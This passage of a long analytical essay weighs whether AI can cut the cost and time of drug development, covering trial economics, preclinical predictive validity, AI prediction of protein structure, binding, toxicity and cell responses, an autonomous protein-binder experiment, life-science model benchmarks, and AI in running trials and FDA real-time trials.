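Santoro gives average costs of about $4 million for a phase 1 trial, $13 million for phase 2, and $20 million, often far more, for phase 3. At those prices, trials for the 1,000 traditional drugs in the earlier example cost $14 billion and produce about 88 approved drugs, or $160 million per approved drug. Only $37 million of that pays for the approved drug's own three trials, so the other 77% is spent on drugs that fail. Filipova and colleagues put the share at roughly 75% for R&D as a whole.

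The $160 million is much lower than the published totals because it leaves out laboratory work, the cost of capital and any repeat trials within a phase. It is still useful for comparing improvements:

| Change | Trial cost per approved drug | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $160 million | |
| Twice as many drugs enter trials, with the same odds | $160 million | 0% |
| Phase 1 success rises from 50% to 75% | $145 million | 10% |
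| Phase 2 success rises from 35% to 52.5% | $120 million | 25% |
| Phase 3 success rises from 50% to 75% | $107 million | 33% |
| Phase 2 and phase 3 success both rise by that much | $80 million | 50% |
| Every trial costs a third less | $107 million | 33% |

Doubling the number of drugs in trials doubles both the total cost and the number of approvals, so the cost per approved drug stays the same. The only clear advantage AI-discovered drugs have shown is better phase 1 results, which save less money than better results in phase 2 or 3 would.

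A more detailed analysis in IQVIA's *Enhancing the Efficiency of Pharmaceutical R&D* supports the same conclusion. It found that success rates, especially in phases 2 and 3, affect efficiency more than anything else. A company that raised its phase 2 success rate from the industry median to the top quarter would save $383 million per approval, while poor success rates can add $821 million.

Filipova and colleagues attributed about 77% of failures to biology, meaning that the drug was unsafe, didn't work, or didn't reach the right part of the body in the right amount. Companies dropped the others for commercial, strategic or undisclosed reasons. The biological failures can include badly designed molecules as well as badly chosen targets. But phase 2 has had the highest failure rate, and *Managing risks in drug discovery* says drugs fail there mainly because they don't work well enough. It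 attributes this chiefly to targets that nobody had properly checked, laboratory models that don't predict what happens in patients, and a lack of suitable biomarkers (measurable signs of whether a drug is acting on the disease).

Companies choose targets and laboratory models during discovery, so much of the money lost in trials goes on mistakes made before the trials began.

### The case for blaming trials anyway

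Some writers on drug development would disagree with this conclusion. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo disputes a suggestion by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who speculated that trials might take only a year once AI designs better drugs. She thinks a lack of intelligence is rarely the main barrier to progress. According to Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, she has argued elsewhere that Eroom's law is mostly due to the cost of clinical development, and that policy changes would do more to counter it than technology would.

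The long-run figures partly support her view. Drugs failed about as often in the 1960s as in the 2010s but were far cheaper to develop then. A high failure rate is only ruinous when each failure is expensive. In the table above, cutting the cost of every trial by a third saves as much as raising phase 3 success from 50% to 75%. Failure rates and trial costs multiply each other, so neither is the whole problem.

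Her case is even stronger on time. If every cancer drug succeeded, the direct cost per approval would fall from $595 million to $85 million, but each drug would still need trials, which take a median of 8.3 years. More effective drugs would shorten them somewhat, because the number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls with the square of its size. A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients. But a small trial can miss rare side effects, and a six-month trial can't show whether a drug is safe to take for five years.

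OpenAI largely agrees with Albergotti in a paper published two months after his article. The paper places the bottleneck in "the clinical pipeline, where time, cost, and attrition compound", and calls trials "the real bottleneck". But attrition means drugs failing, and the paper adds that even modest improvements in selecting drugs could have large effects later on. OpenAI can therefore accept Albergotti's third premise in this form and still believe better discovery is valuable.

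### Why better tests matter more than more molecules

Before a trial, researchers rank candidate drugs using a substitute for patients, such as cells in a dish, a mouse with an artificial version of the disease, or a computer model. Predictive validity is how closely that ranking matches the one they would get by testing every candidate in patients. It can be expressed as a correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the ranking is no better than chance.

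Scannell and Bosley argued in 2016 that drugmakers had underestimated how much it matters whether preclinical tests predict outcomes in patients. They found that raising the correlation between test results and those outcomes by 0.1 can be worth as much as screening 100 times as many candidates. Scannell broadly agrees when Lubroth puts this result to him.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the candidates' true benefit to patients follows a bell curve, and researchers choose the candidate that scores highest in the test. The table shows how far above the average candidate their choice will be, in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread).

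| Correlation between test and patients | Best of 100 candidates | Best of 10,000 candidates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 1.16 |

With the poorer test, screening 10,000 candidates instead of 100 improves the choice from 0.50 to 0.77. The slightly better test reaches 0.75 with just 100 candidates. When the test is poor, many of the 10,000 candidates score well for reasons unrelated to helping patients.

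The advantage depends on how bad the test was to begin with. On the same assumptions, going from 0.5 to 0.6 is worth less than a hundredfold increase in screening. So the argument is most persuasive for diseases with poor laboratory models, and Scannell thinks the industry has ended up working on those. Good animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure led to good drugs, which are now cheap generics, and companies moved on to diseases with poor models, such as advanced Alzheimer's and solid cancers. He believes this shift to poorer models offset the huge gains in screening speed.

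This explanation of why better tools didn't bring more drugs per dollar is plausible but hard to prove, because researchers can't measure a model's predictive validity until enough drugs have succeeded or failed in people. Scannell also has a professional interest in the subject, since he has advised companies that sell better laboratory models or use AI with them.

Scannell argues that companies don't build better models because competitors would share the benefits. A company can patent a new molecule, but once it publishes early trial results, competitors learn which target it chose and can make their own drugs against it without having paid for the model. Companies therefore spend too much on molecules. Scannell reports that about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials in 2018, based on models that nearly everyone involved thought inadequate. He expects AI to make this worse if its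 data come from the same models, because it will only increase "the number of wrong answers you can generate per second".

### Checking a target with human genetics

Researchers can use human genetics to test a target before anyone has made a drug. Some people inherit a version of a gene that makes less of a protein, or makes a version that barely works. If they get a disease less often than others do, a drug that blocks the protein has a better chance of preventing or treating that disease. For example, people born with a faulty gene for the protein PCSK9 have low cholesterol and less heart disease, and drugs that block the protein lower cholesterol in other people too.

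In *Bending the drug R&D productivity curve with human genetics*, the geneticist Matt Nelson argues that the growing catalog of such findings should raise success rates and cut costs. Scannell, though generally wary of what he calls "genetic triumphalism", agrees that a target is less risky when there is genetic evidence that it causes the disease.

The benefit can be large even if genetics only improves the mix of drugs a company starts with. Scannell and his colleague John Mellnik split a drug's chance of passing any test into two parts: the chance that it is good and passes, plus the chance that it is bad and passes anyway. Suppose 10 of every 100 candidates would work in patients, and laboratory tests pass 80% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. Eight good drugs and 36 bad ones go into trials, so the company runs trials on 5.5 drugs for each one that works. If better targets raise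 the number of good candidates from 10 to 20 and the laboratory tests stay the same, 16 good drugs and 32 bad ones go into trials, or three for each one that works. Making ten times as many candidates with the original mix would leave the ratio at 5.5.

Scannell notes that genetics has been much less useful for common diseases in which single genes play a small part, and disappointing in psychiatry. Some successful drugs act on many proteins at once, so looking for a single target may be a mistake in those cases.

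Companies also don't try many new targets. *The clinical trials puzzle* counts 339 new drugs that entered trials between 2011 and 2020, and only 88 of them acted on a protein that no earlier drug had targeted. This suggests a shortage of new targets that companies are willing to pursue, which would be a bottleneck in discovery. The small share of new targets also makes it harder to blame every failure on an unknown target, since about nine in ten drugs still failed in those years. However, a familiar protein can be the wrong target for a new disease, and a drug aimed at the right target can fail because the molecule is poor.

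### How much of the premise survives

Albergotti is right that medicine doesn't lack candidate molecules. The history of cheaper chemistry and screening gives little reason to expect much from a larger supply, and trial costs give even less, because an AI that only produced more candidates of the same quality wouldn't reduce the trial cost per approved drug. He is also right that trials account for most of the wait and have become more expensive to run.

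But discovery also determines which drugs go into those trials. A better molecule can help even against an old target, as zasocitinib showed by beating Sotyktu. Choosing better targets would help more, because so many drugs fail in phase 2 for lack of effect. On the figures above, raising success rates in phases 2 and 3 by half would halve the trial cost per approved drug.

The best defense of Albergotti's position is that companies may need to test more ideas in people to choose better targets. Scannell points out that researchers in the 1950s and 1960s sometimes discovered drugs by observing their effects in patients, without knowing the target, and that they tested on patients in ways nobody would accept today. If small human studies were quicker and cheaper, companies could learn early that a target was wrong. In that case, part of the discovery problem is a problem with trials, and an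 AI could avoid it only by predicting from existing data what a drug will do in a patient.

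## What the models can and cannot predict from existing data

Albergotti's fourth premise is that AI isn't good at this kind of prediction, mainly because the data are sparse. But researchers use different models to predict a protein's shape, whether a molecule will bind to it, what the body will do with the molecule, how cells will respond, and whether patients will get better. Models now predict the shapes of many proteins well, but there is little evidence that any model can predict which drugs will help patients.

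### Protein structure and motion

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which drug designers usually want to know. The data for predicting it are unusually good. For decades, researchers have added the structures they determine by experiment to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive with more than 200,000 entries. Accuracy is also simple to measure by comparing each atom's predicted position with its position found by experiment. CASP, a regular structure-prediction competition, tests models on unpublished structures so that entrants can't look up the answers. Mao and Yan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, credit AlphaFold2, the Google DeepMind model that won in 2020, with near-experimental accuracy.

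Newer models such as AlphaFold3 and Boltz-2 also predict how a protein and a drug molecule fit together, but less reliably. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* cites a test on structures released after the models' training cutoff. Accuracy depended heavily on how closely a structure resembled the training data, and the models mostly reproduced arrangements from that data. They would be least useful to a company designing a new kind of molecule for a poorly studied protein.

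Albergotti's remark that we don't know why proteins move as they do is still fair. Movement matters because some proteins have a pocket for a drug only part of the time. KRAS, a protein that drives many cancers, seemed impossible to target until a molecule bonded to it and revealed a pocket that its usual structure lacks. Simulations and some newer models can now suggest where such pockets might open. But MYC, another cancer driver, has no stable shape where a drug would need to act. According to the same review, the decisive advances on both proteins came from experiments and conventional computing, and generative AI hasn't yet contributed to a clinically successful drug against either.

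### Binding to a target

According to the review, the best physics-based calculations for small molecules reach roughly "chemical accuracy" in favorable cases. This conventionally means an error of about 1 kilocalorie per mole, or a factor of about five in how tightly the molecule binds. That is accurate enough to tell a strong binder from a weak one, but not to choose between two good ones.

Progress has been faster with designed proteins. A binder is a protein that sticks to a chosen target, as antibody drugs do. Success is usually measured by the hit rate, the share of designs that bind in the lab. Early projects had to screen 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find binders, while recent ones need tens or hundreds.

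Small binders are the easiest to design. Biohub, a nonprofit research organization, tested its ESMFold2 model on five targets and got hit rates of 36–88% for these "minibinders" and 15–29% for formats derived from antibodies, which are closer to existing medicines. In *Drug-like antibodies with low immunogenicity in human panels designed with Latent-X2* (2025), researchers found binders for half of 18 targets after testing only 4 to 24 designs per target in each format. They also exposed blood samples from human donors to some of the antibodies and saw little immune reaction.

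### Anthropic's binder experiment

In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, published a larger experiment, *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026). Two versions of the model, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, received a 16,000-word guide to running a design project and the names of 16 targets. The guide specified small proteins of 50 to 120 amino acids, but Claude had to choose where on each target they should bind and work out their structures and sequences. Claude researched the targets, installed open-source design programs, generated and scored candidates, and delivered 30 ranked designs per target within 24 or 48 hours.

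Two outside labs, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made the proteins and measured binding without knowing which model had designed them or how Claude had ranked them. One target clumped during testing, which left 15 targets and 1,320 designs.

| Model and format | Designs tested | Bound | Hit rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.8, all targets in one session | 390 | 88 | 22.6% |
| Mythos Preview, all targets in one session | 390 | 104 | 26.7% |
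| Mythos Preview, one session per target | 450 | 158 | 35.1% |
| Opus 4.8, one session each for two hard targets | 90 | 4 | 4.4% |
| Total | 1,320 | 354 | 26.8% |

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) compares these figures with a typical hit rate of 10–15%, which Anthropic calculated from a public database. A fairer comparison is with Adaptyv's open design competitions, where the same lab tested other people's designs against six of the same targets. Of Claude's 90 designs for RBX1, a protein involved in breaking down other proteins, 28 bound, compared with 9 of 245 competition entries. Adaptyv wrote that Claude surpassed the hit rates of all its competitions, but Shanehsazzadeh found a statistically clear advantage on only four of the six targets. Claude's reading material also included the results of four competitions.

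Hit rates varied far more between targets than between models. Of 90 designs against TREM2, a receptor on immune cells, 72 bound, but none of the 90 against maltose-binding protein, which comes from bacteria, did. Claude's scoring method did little to predict that failure, because the maltose-binding protein designs scored nearly as well as those for some targets where many designs bound. Among the designs that bound, higher scores correlated only weakly with tighter binding (0.16).

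Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* later reported a hit rate of nearly 50% for a newer model, Mythos 5.1, on 12 targets. Mythos Preview's rate on its own best 12 targets, with one session per target, works out to 44%, so the choice of targets could explain much of the improvement.

The specialized programs made the predictions. Claude's ranking was about as good as the score it got from three structure-prediction models, but no better. Claude knew how to run these programs and did the work, which normally takes a specialist days or weeks. This matters for OpenAI's proposal because a language model can be useful in drug discovery without itself being accurate about biology, although the programs it runs may be free to everyone.

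A 27% hit rate means that most designs failed, but a lab can test 30 designs in a few weeks and keep the ones that bind. A model can be less accurate and still be useful if its mistakes are easy to find, as they are here. Binding is only the first step toward a drug, though. Shanehsazzadeh didn't test whether any design had a useful effect, and Anthropic notes that minibinders aren't a standard type of drug. Adaptyv lists the remaining steps, including stability, manufacturing, effects in living cells, and evidence of safety and benefit.

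### Absorption and toxicity

A molecule that binds well can still fail because the body doesn't absorb it, breaks it down too quickly, or suffers harm from it. Drug researchers group these properties as ADMET (absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity). Companies routinely measure them but keep much of the data private.

For a yes-or-no property such as toxicity, a common measure of accuracy is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen toxic compound a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Even a mediocre model can be a useful filter. If 100 of 1,000 compounds are toxic, a model might correctly classify 80% of the toxic ones and 80% of the harmless ones. Researchers who discard every compound it classifies as toxic would keep 740, of which only 20 are toxic, so the toxic share would fall from 10% to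 under 3%. They would also lose 180 harmless compounds, which is acceptable when there are plenty of candidates.

The high phase 1 success rate of AI-discovered drugs may partly reflect this kind of filtering, though the choice of familiar targets could also explain it. Safety prediction still has large gaps. Mao and Yan attribute about 30% of phase 2 failures to toxicity and say this share has barely changed in two decades. Rare or slow-acting harms are especially hard to predict from laboratory measurements, because a compound can look safe in isolated cells and still damage an organ over several months.

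### How a cell responds

A drug that sticks to its target is useful only if this changes what cells do in the right way. To study such changes, researchers turn a gene up or down and measure the activity of thousands of other genes in the same cell. Blocking a protein with a drug is somewhat like turning down its gene, so a model that could predict the effects of untested gene changes would help researchers choose targets.

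The data are sparse. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which make about 200 million possible pairs. A standard dataset on changing two genes at once covers 124 pairs, in one line of leukemia cells.

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) used that dataset to test seven deep learning models. Five were foundation models, which developers first train on a large general collection of data (here, measurements of single cells) and then adapt to specific tasks. The researchers trained all seven on the results for 100 single genes and 62 pairs, then had them predict the results for the other 62 pairs. They measured error as the distance between predicted and actual activity across the 1,000 most active genes, and repeated the test with five random splits of the pairs.

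For comparison, they used a formula that just adds the effects of the two single changes:

*prediction for A and B together = result for A + result for B − result with no change*

If a gene's activity is 5.0 in untreated cells, 6.0 after change A and 4.5 after change B, the formula predicts 5.5 for both changes together. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this formula.

The formula can't predict interactions, where two changes together have an effect that their separate effects wouldn't suggest. None of the seven models detected interactions better than a rule that always predicts no change from untreated cells, although a sophisticated model ought to have the advantage there.

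Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also tested predictions for single genes that the models had never seen altered, using three other datasets. This time they compared the models with the average of all the training results, and with a linear model:

*Y ≈ GWPᵀ + b*

Here *Y* is the activity of every measured gene after every change, and *b* is each gene's average activity. *G* contains ten numbers for each measured gene, *P* contains ten for each altered gene, and *W* is a grid of weights chosen so that the predictions fit the training data as closely as possible. None of the deep learning models consistently beat either the average or the linear model.

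To find out what the foundation models had learned, the researchers put numerical descriptions of genes from two of them into the linear model. These worked little better than descriptions drawn from the training data alone. Describing the altered genes with results from similar experiments in another cell line helped much more, and that version consistently beat everything else. The models had learned little from measurements of millions of undisturbed cells about what happens when a gene is altered. This supports Albergotti's explanation, because the models had plenty of data but lacked the right kind.

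The researchers asked the models' developers to check their code, which makes a simple mistake less likely. They used only four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines, but others have found similar results. At Pfizer, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) beat the leading deep learning methods with a simple baseline in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms*. In *Systema*, simple averages did about as well as three established models across ten datasets.

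### Have later models overturned the result?

Later work has shown that the linear model isn't the best method available, but deep learning hasn't clearly replaced it. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on six datasets. The best was a random forest (an older technique that averages many decision trees) that used information from Gene Ontology, a public catalog of what genes do. The second best was a random forest that used gene descriptions from scFoundation, one of the foundation models, so training on undisturbed cells seems to have some value.

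Predicting responses in a new type of cell is harder. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (Sharma and Zelezniak, 2026) presents a linear method that outperformed other methods that use no outside biological knowledge on cell lines missing from the training data. The paper also cites an evaluation which found that current models mainly predict the part of a response that different cells share. That is a serious weakness for drug discovery, where researchers often want a drug to affect diseased cells and leave healthy ones alone.

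Some of the disagreement is about how to score the models. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, considers the question open because foundation models do better on some newer measures. But newer measures can also mislead. Panagopoulos and colleagues describe a common procedure that copies a model's single prediction many times to match the number of real cells and treats the copies as independent evidence. With 100 copies and 100 untreated cells, this inflates the test statistic more than sevenfold, so tiny predicted effects look significant. The procedure also distorts one popular measure, on which the top-ranked method changed in 87% of comparisons when the researchers scored thousands of genes instead of 50.

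As of November 2026, the 2025 result still largely holds. The tests also covered only the effects of altering genes in laboratory cells, which are easier to predict than a drug's effects in a person.

### Benefit in patients

Few drugs have been through trials, and each trial tests one dose range in one group of patients, so a model has little data to learn from. Companies also leave many failures unpublished. To measure a model's accuracy, researchers have to check whether the drugs it ranks highest do better in later trials, which takes years.

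OpenAI worked with the start-up Babylon Biosciences in 2025 to train language models to identify why a drug might miss its main goal in a trial, according to Fierce Biotech's *With fine-tuned AI models, OpenAI, Babylon aim to predict clinical trial successes*. Babylon's drug developers designed a grading system to score each answer, and training pushed the model toward higher-scoring answers. This could be useful even without a better understanding of biology, since a model might learn to recognize badly designed trials or diseases where drugs usually fail. A company could then avoid some bad investments, but it would still need to find a better drug.

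Trial results don't show much improvement in prediction here. Mao and Yan attribute 50–60% of phase 2 failures to drugs not working, and *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes that AI hasn't yet reduced failures in trials.

### What the tests of GPT-Rosalind measure

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a language model for life-science research, in April 2026. It reads papers, searches databases, plans experiments, analyzes data and runs specialized tools. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* reports that OpenAI designed it to synthesize evidence and suggest hypotheses, not to replace expert judgment or real-world testing. Most of its published scores therefore measure research skills and are weak evidence of whether it can predict how a drug will behave.

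The most relevant launch test used unpublished RNA sequences from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, so the model couldn't have seen the answers in training. The model had to predict what sequences would do and design new ones. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) compares the model's results with 57 earlier scores from human experts. The best of the model's ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile on prediction and around the 84th on design.

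Taking the best of ten attempts inflates these results. The best of ten human scores drawn at random would fall at about the 91st percentile on average. By that standard, GPT-Rosalind did slightly better than a typical expert on prediction and somewhat worse on design, unless the human scores were also the best of several attempts.

On other tests, GPT-Rosalind was only modestly better than OpenAI's general models. The Decoder reports the BixBench scores from the launch. The other scores come from OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, which describes a later version of the model.

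| Test | Task | GPT-Rosalind | OpenAI's general model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BixBench | Analyze biological data | 75.1% | 73.2% (GPT-5.4) |
| MedChemBench | Medicinal chemistry, including predicting potency and toxicity | 27.5% | 25.1% (GPT-5.5) |
| GeneBench | Long analyses of genetic data | 21.6% | 20.4% (GPT-5.5) |
| LabWorkBench | Link changes in lab procedures to their results | 63.2% | 55.8% (GPT-5.5) |

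LabWorkBench has the largest gap and uses private data, so the model is unlikely to have memorized the answers. The low MedChemBench score is hard to interpret because the test mixes predictions about molecules with reading chemical structures and planning how to make molecules.

OpenAI's broadest test is *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues), a set of 750 tasks, each with its own scoring guide, written by 173 scientists with industry experience. One task supplies gene activity data from a slice of cervical cancer and asks for the one or two most promising targeted therapies. Models got one attempt, could search the internet, and needed 70% of the points to pass. GPT-Rosalind did best of five models, passing 36.1% of the tasks. There were 171 tasks that no model passed. An answer counts as right if experts accept it, so a right answer may still name a treatment that doesn't work.

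### What new data could change

The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit affiliate, agrees with Albergotti that data are a problem. In September 2026 it announced more than $125 million in grants for public scientific datasets. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) write that AI can make progress in parts of mathematics without new observations, but they expect many of the remaining breakthroughs in disease to need more data.

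One grant goes to OpenADMET, which will measure how small molecules behave in the body (their ADMET properties), publish the data, and run competitions in which entrants predict results they haven't seen. Mahajan and Trefethen base this approach on the example of AlphaFold2, which was trained on the Protein Data Bank and demonstrated its accuracy in the CASP competition. ADMET is a good candidate for the same approach because labs can measure many of the properties cheaply and in the same way for thousands of molecules.

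The benefit to patients may be smaller than Mahajan and Trefethen suggest. They write that 90% of drugs fail in trials, often because their absorption and movement around the body are hard to predict. Better ADMET data won't help when a drug acts on the wrong target, and AI-discovered drugs already do well in phase 1, where these properties matter most.

Two of the other grants involve data closer to patients. CTD Commons will try to acquire the regulatory files of failed drugs, including animal safety studies and letters from the FDA, and make them public. The University of North Carolina will study hundreds of tumors to improve personalized cancer vaccines. Designers of these vaccines now use a tumor's genetic sequence to guess which targets appear on its cells. The university will measure those targets directly and measure how strongly the patient's immune system reacts to them.

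Data on whether drugs work in people cost far more to create. Santoro puts the average cost of a phase 2 trial at $13 million, so the entire $125 million would pay for fewer than ten. Old files are a cheaper source, but they only cover drugs and targets that someone has already tried.

### More computing or more experiments

Albergotti's premise is out of date for predicting the structures of well-studied proteins and designing proteins that bind to them, and it was already doubtful for both in February 2026. It is still partly right about toxicity, protein movement and unfamiliar chemistry, and it holds for cell responses and benefit in patients. The areas where the models are weak matter most for choosing targets, which is consistent with AI-discovered drugs having done better in phase 1 than in phase 2.

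His explanation also creates a problem for Altman's version of the royalty deal, in which OpenAI would contribute billions of dollars' worth of computing. Anthropic's binder project, in its most generous format, budgeted only $10,000 per target for running the specialized models, not counting Claude's own use or the lab tests. For predicting cell responses, more experimental data helped most, and a larger model didn't make up for the lack of it. More computing could still help AI plan better experiments or find patterns that people have missed in existing results. But a biotech company testing whether it has the right target may need money for experiments more than computing.

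## What AI can save in running trials

The most expensive of those experiments are human trials. Albergotti's fifth premise is that AI would bring them only "marginal gains, not exponential ones," but he gives no figures. If "exponential" means gains that keep compounding, as they have for computer chips, he is right, because researchers have to wait to see what happens to patients. But consultants and officials estimate that AI could save roughly 15% to 40% of trial time, which would be more than marginal, though most of their figures are forecasts.

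### From design to submission

A company begins with a protocol, which sets out who may join the trial, what treatment they get and which outcome will decide whether the drug works. AI can compare a draft with past trials and patient records to estimate how many people each entry rule would exclude. For example, if five rules each exclude 10% of the remaining patients, only 59% can join. Dropping two of the rules raises that to 73%, or about a quarter more candidates.

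Next the company picks sites, the hospitals and clinics that will treat the patients. According to *Achieving best-in-class clinical trial delivery*, an article by the consulting firm McKinsey, AI can help predict which sites will perform well and how fast patients will enroll. But some patients may have no good site nearby. McKinsey estimates from US insurance claims that only 10% of people with schizophrenia could join a trial where they already get care, and about a third would have to drive more than an hour. Software can show where a new site would help, but the site would still need staff.

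Each site then needs contracts, training and paperwork before it can open. Another McKinsey article, *Faster, smarter trials*, estimates that modern software could make this stage 15–20% faster. AI agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks on their own, could chase missing documents. To speed up recruitment, language models can turn doctors' notes into searchable data. An agent inside a hospital's records system could also flag a suitable patient as soon as a doctor makes a relevant decision, though the patient would still have to agree to take part.

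During treatment, AI can watch for safety problems, predict who will drop out, and help measure results. In December 2025 the FDA qualified its first AI tool for drug development, AIM-NASH, which helps pathologists score liver biopsies. OpenAI cites the decision as evidence that regulators are adapting. More consistent scores could reduce the number of patients a trial needs, but they don't change how long a liver takes to respond to the drug. Similarly, better software won't shorten the 52 weeks for which Insilico plans to treat patients in its phase 3 trial of rentosertib.

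The clearest measured saving comes after the last patient's last visit, when staff resolve missing and contradictory entries and then lock the database so that the analysis can start. McKinsey reports that this step took less than 24 hours instead of more than 30 days in the trial of the Pfizer–BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine. McKinsey credits a system that combined data from different sources, but such a system isn't necessarily AI. A month is also only about 1% of the 7.5 years that clinical development takes on average.

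Finally, the company writes up the results and applies for approval. McKinsey's *Boosting biopharma R&D performance with a next-generation technology stack* describes companies using generative AI to produce study reports and applications "in record times".

The table below adds up the steps for an invented phase 3 trial. The start-up figure uses McKinsey's higher estimate, and the data-cleaning figure follows the Pfizer example. The improvements in recruitment and writing are generous guesses.

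| Step | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start-up | 8 months | 6.4 months |
| Recruitment | 18 months | 12 months |
| Follow-up of the last patient | 12 months | 12 months |
| Data cleaning | 1 month | about a day |
| Report and application | 5 months | 2.5 months |
| Total | 44 months | about 33 months |

The trial gets 25% shorter, and more than half of the time saved comes from recruitment. Even if AI did all the start-up work, data cleaning and writing instantly, recruitment and follow-up would still take two years.

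There is little sign of such savings across the industry so far. According to the commentary in ProMarket, AI has made almost no difference to the cost of trials or to failures within them. The IQVIA Institute found that trials took longer in 2025 than in 2024. McKinsey itself reports that 40–50% of the 20 largest drug companies have invested heavily in modernizing their trial software, and that many of these have yet to see a clear return.

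### Simulated control patients

Many trials compare a new drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, so many volunteers, often half, don't get the new drug. A model trained on past patients' records can predict how each volunteer would have fared without the new drug. Developers call this prediction a digital twin.

The most ambitious use is to replace the control group with a model's predictions, which could halve the number of patients. But any error in the model then looks like an effect of the drug. Suppose patients' lung capacity would really fall by 100 mL without treatment, and the model predicts a fall of 150 mL. A useless drug would appear to preserve 50 mL, and enrolling more patients wouldn't correct the mistake.

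Regulators are wary of comparisons with past patients for this reason. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, by two of the FDA's leaders (Prasad and Makary, 2026), lists a contemporary rather than historical control group among the things that make a result credible. Exceptions are easier to justify in rare diseases, where there may be too few patients for two groups. Citizen Health, a start-up for families affected by such diseases, will supply symptom histories from medical records as the comparison in a trial for FOXG1 syndrome, a severe disorder of brain development. OpenAI, whose models Citizen Health uses, says the FDA agrees on the study design. The records come from real patients, so they avoid the errors of a simulation, but those patients may still differ from the ones in the trial.

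A safer method keeps a randomly chosen control group and uses the predictions to reduce noise. Some patients do badly because they were very ill at the start, and a model can account for part of that variation. If *r* is the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes, then:

*patients needed = original number × (1 − r²)*

With a correlation of 0.5, a trial that would otherwise need 400 patients would need 300. An inaccurate model reduces the number of patients needed by less, but it doesn't bias the result toward the drug, because random assignment spreads the model's errors evenly across both groups. The European Medicines Agency accepted a version of this method in 2022 for phase 2 and 3 trials with continuous outcomes, such as lung capacity. FDA guidance from 2023 also allows companies to adjust for patients' characteristics at the start of a trial.

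Statisticians already do this without AI, using simple facts such as age and disease severity. If those facts alone give a correlation of 0.4, the trial needs 336 patients, so the AI saves only another 36. It also speeds up recruitment but does not shorten the follow-up.

### Where "more than 20%" comes from

In its April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI wrote that, by one analysis, AI tools could cut "clinical-phase timelines by more than 20 percent". Axios repeated the figure. Neither named the analysis, but it appears to be McKinsey's *Faster, smarter trials*. That is the first link at the foot of OpenAI's page, and the links seem to follow the order of the claims above them.

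McKinsey's text doesn't give that number. Besides the 15–20% for start-up, McKinsey estimates that companies could "potentially" shorten trials by 15–30% by using AI and data from ordinary medical care to choose better endpoints, the outcomes that a trial measures. OpenAI may have taken the middle of that range, 22.5%. If so, it applied an estimate about endpoints to a much longer list of tools, including ones that find patients and monitor safety. It would also have applied an estimate for the length of a trial to the whole clinical phase, which includes the gaps between trials. McKinsey, which advises drug companies on this kind of modernization, doesn't explain how it calculated the range.

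Taken at face value, a 20% cut would save 1.5 of the 7.5 years. That would help patients and a company waiting to sell its drug, but it is only 10–12.5% of the 12 to 15 years from research to approval.

### How much of the wait is paperwork

A larger saving is possible if much of clinical development is delay between steps. According to Axios' *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time* (2026), Makary told reporters as FDA commissioner that 45% of the time between a phase 1 trial and an application for approval is "dead time" spent on paperwork and other administrative tasks. Jeremy Walsh, the agency's chief AI officer, saw an opportunity to save 20–40% of overall trial time, or 1.5 to 3 years out of 7.5.

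Makary's figure also implies an upper limit. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest alone, clinical development takes:

*7.5 × (1 − p + p/s) years*

If *p* is 45%, the total falls to 5.8 years when the administrative work is twice as fast, 4.5 years when it is ten times as fast, and 4.1 years when it is instant. The first doubling saves 1.7 years, and all further speedups combined can save at most another 1.7. The whole process therefore can't keep doubling in speed, which is the best argument for Albergotti's premise.

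Even 4.1 years is probably too optimistic. Makary was promoting a plan to reduce the dead time, and companies also use the gaps between trials to raise money and decide whether a drug is worth continuing. Still, finishing in 5.8 years instead of 7.5 would be more than a "marginal" improvement.

### What the FDA changed in 2026

Makary and Walsh were announcing real-time trials, in which the FDA sees selected results as they come in. Reviewers normally wait for the company to gather and submit its data. In a real-time trial, they could learn promptly that a patient has developed a fever or that a tumor has shrunk, according to RAPS's *FDA announces efforts to advance real-time clinical trials*. Paradigm Health's software extracts these signals from the trial sites' records, and the FDA doesn't collect all of the patient data.

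The FDA began with two cancer trials. It has received and checked signals from AstraZeneca's phase 2 trial in mantle cell lymphoma, a blood cancer. Amgen was still choosing sites for its phase 1b trial in small cell lung cancer at the time of the April announcement. According to HIT Consultant (2026), the FDA wants to remove the pause between phases and planned a broader pilot for the summer. Walsh thought the plan could save "months, if not years", as quoted in Bloomberg's *FDA Plans to Speed Up Drug Trials With Real-Time Data, AI* (2026). IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Clinical Trial Pilot* (2026), updated in November, reports no results from the pilot and describes the time savings as aspirations.

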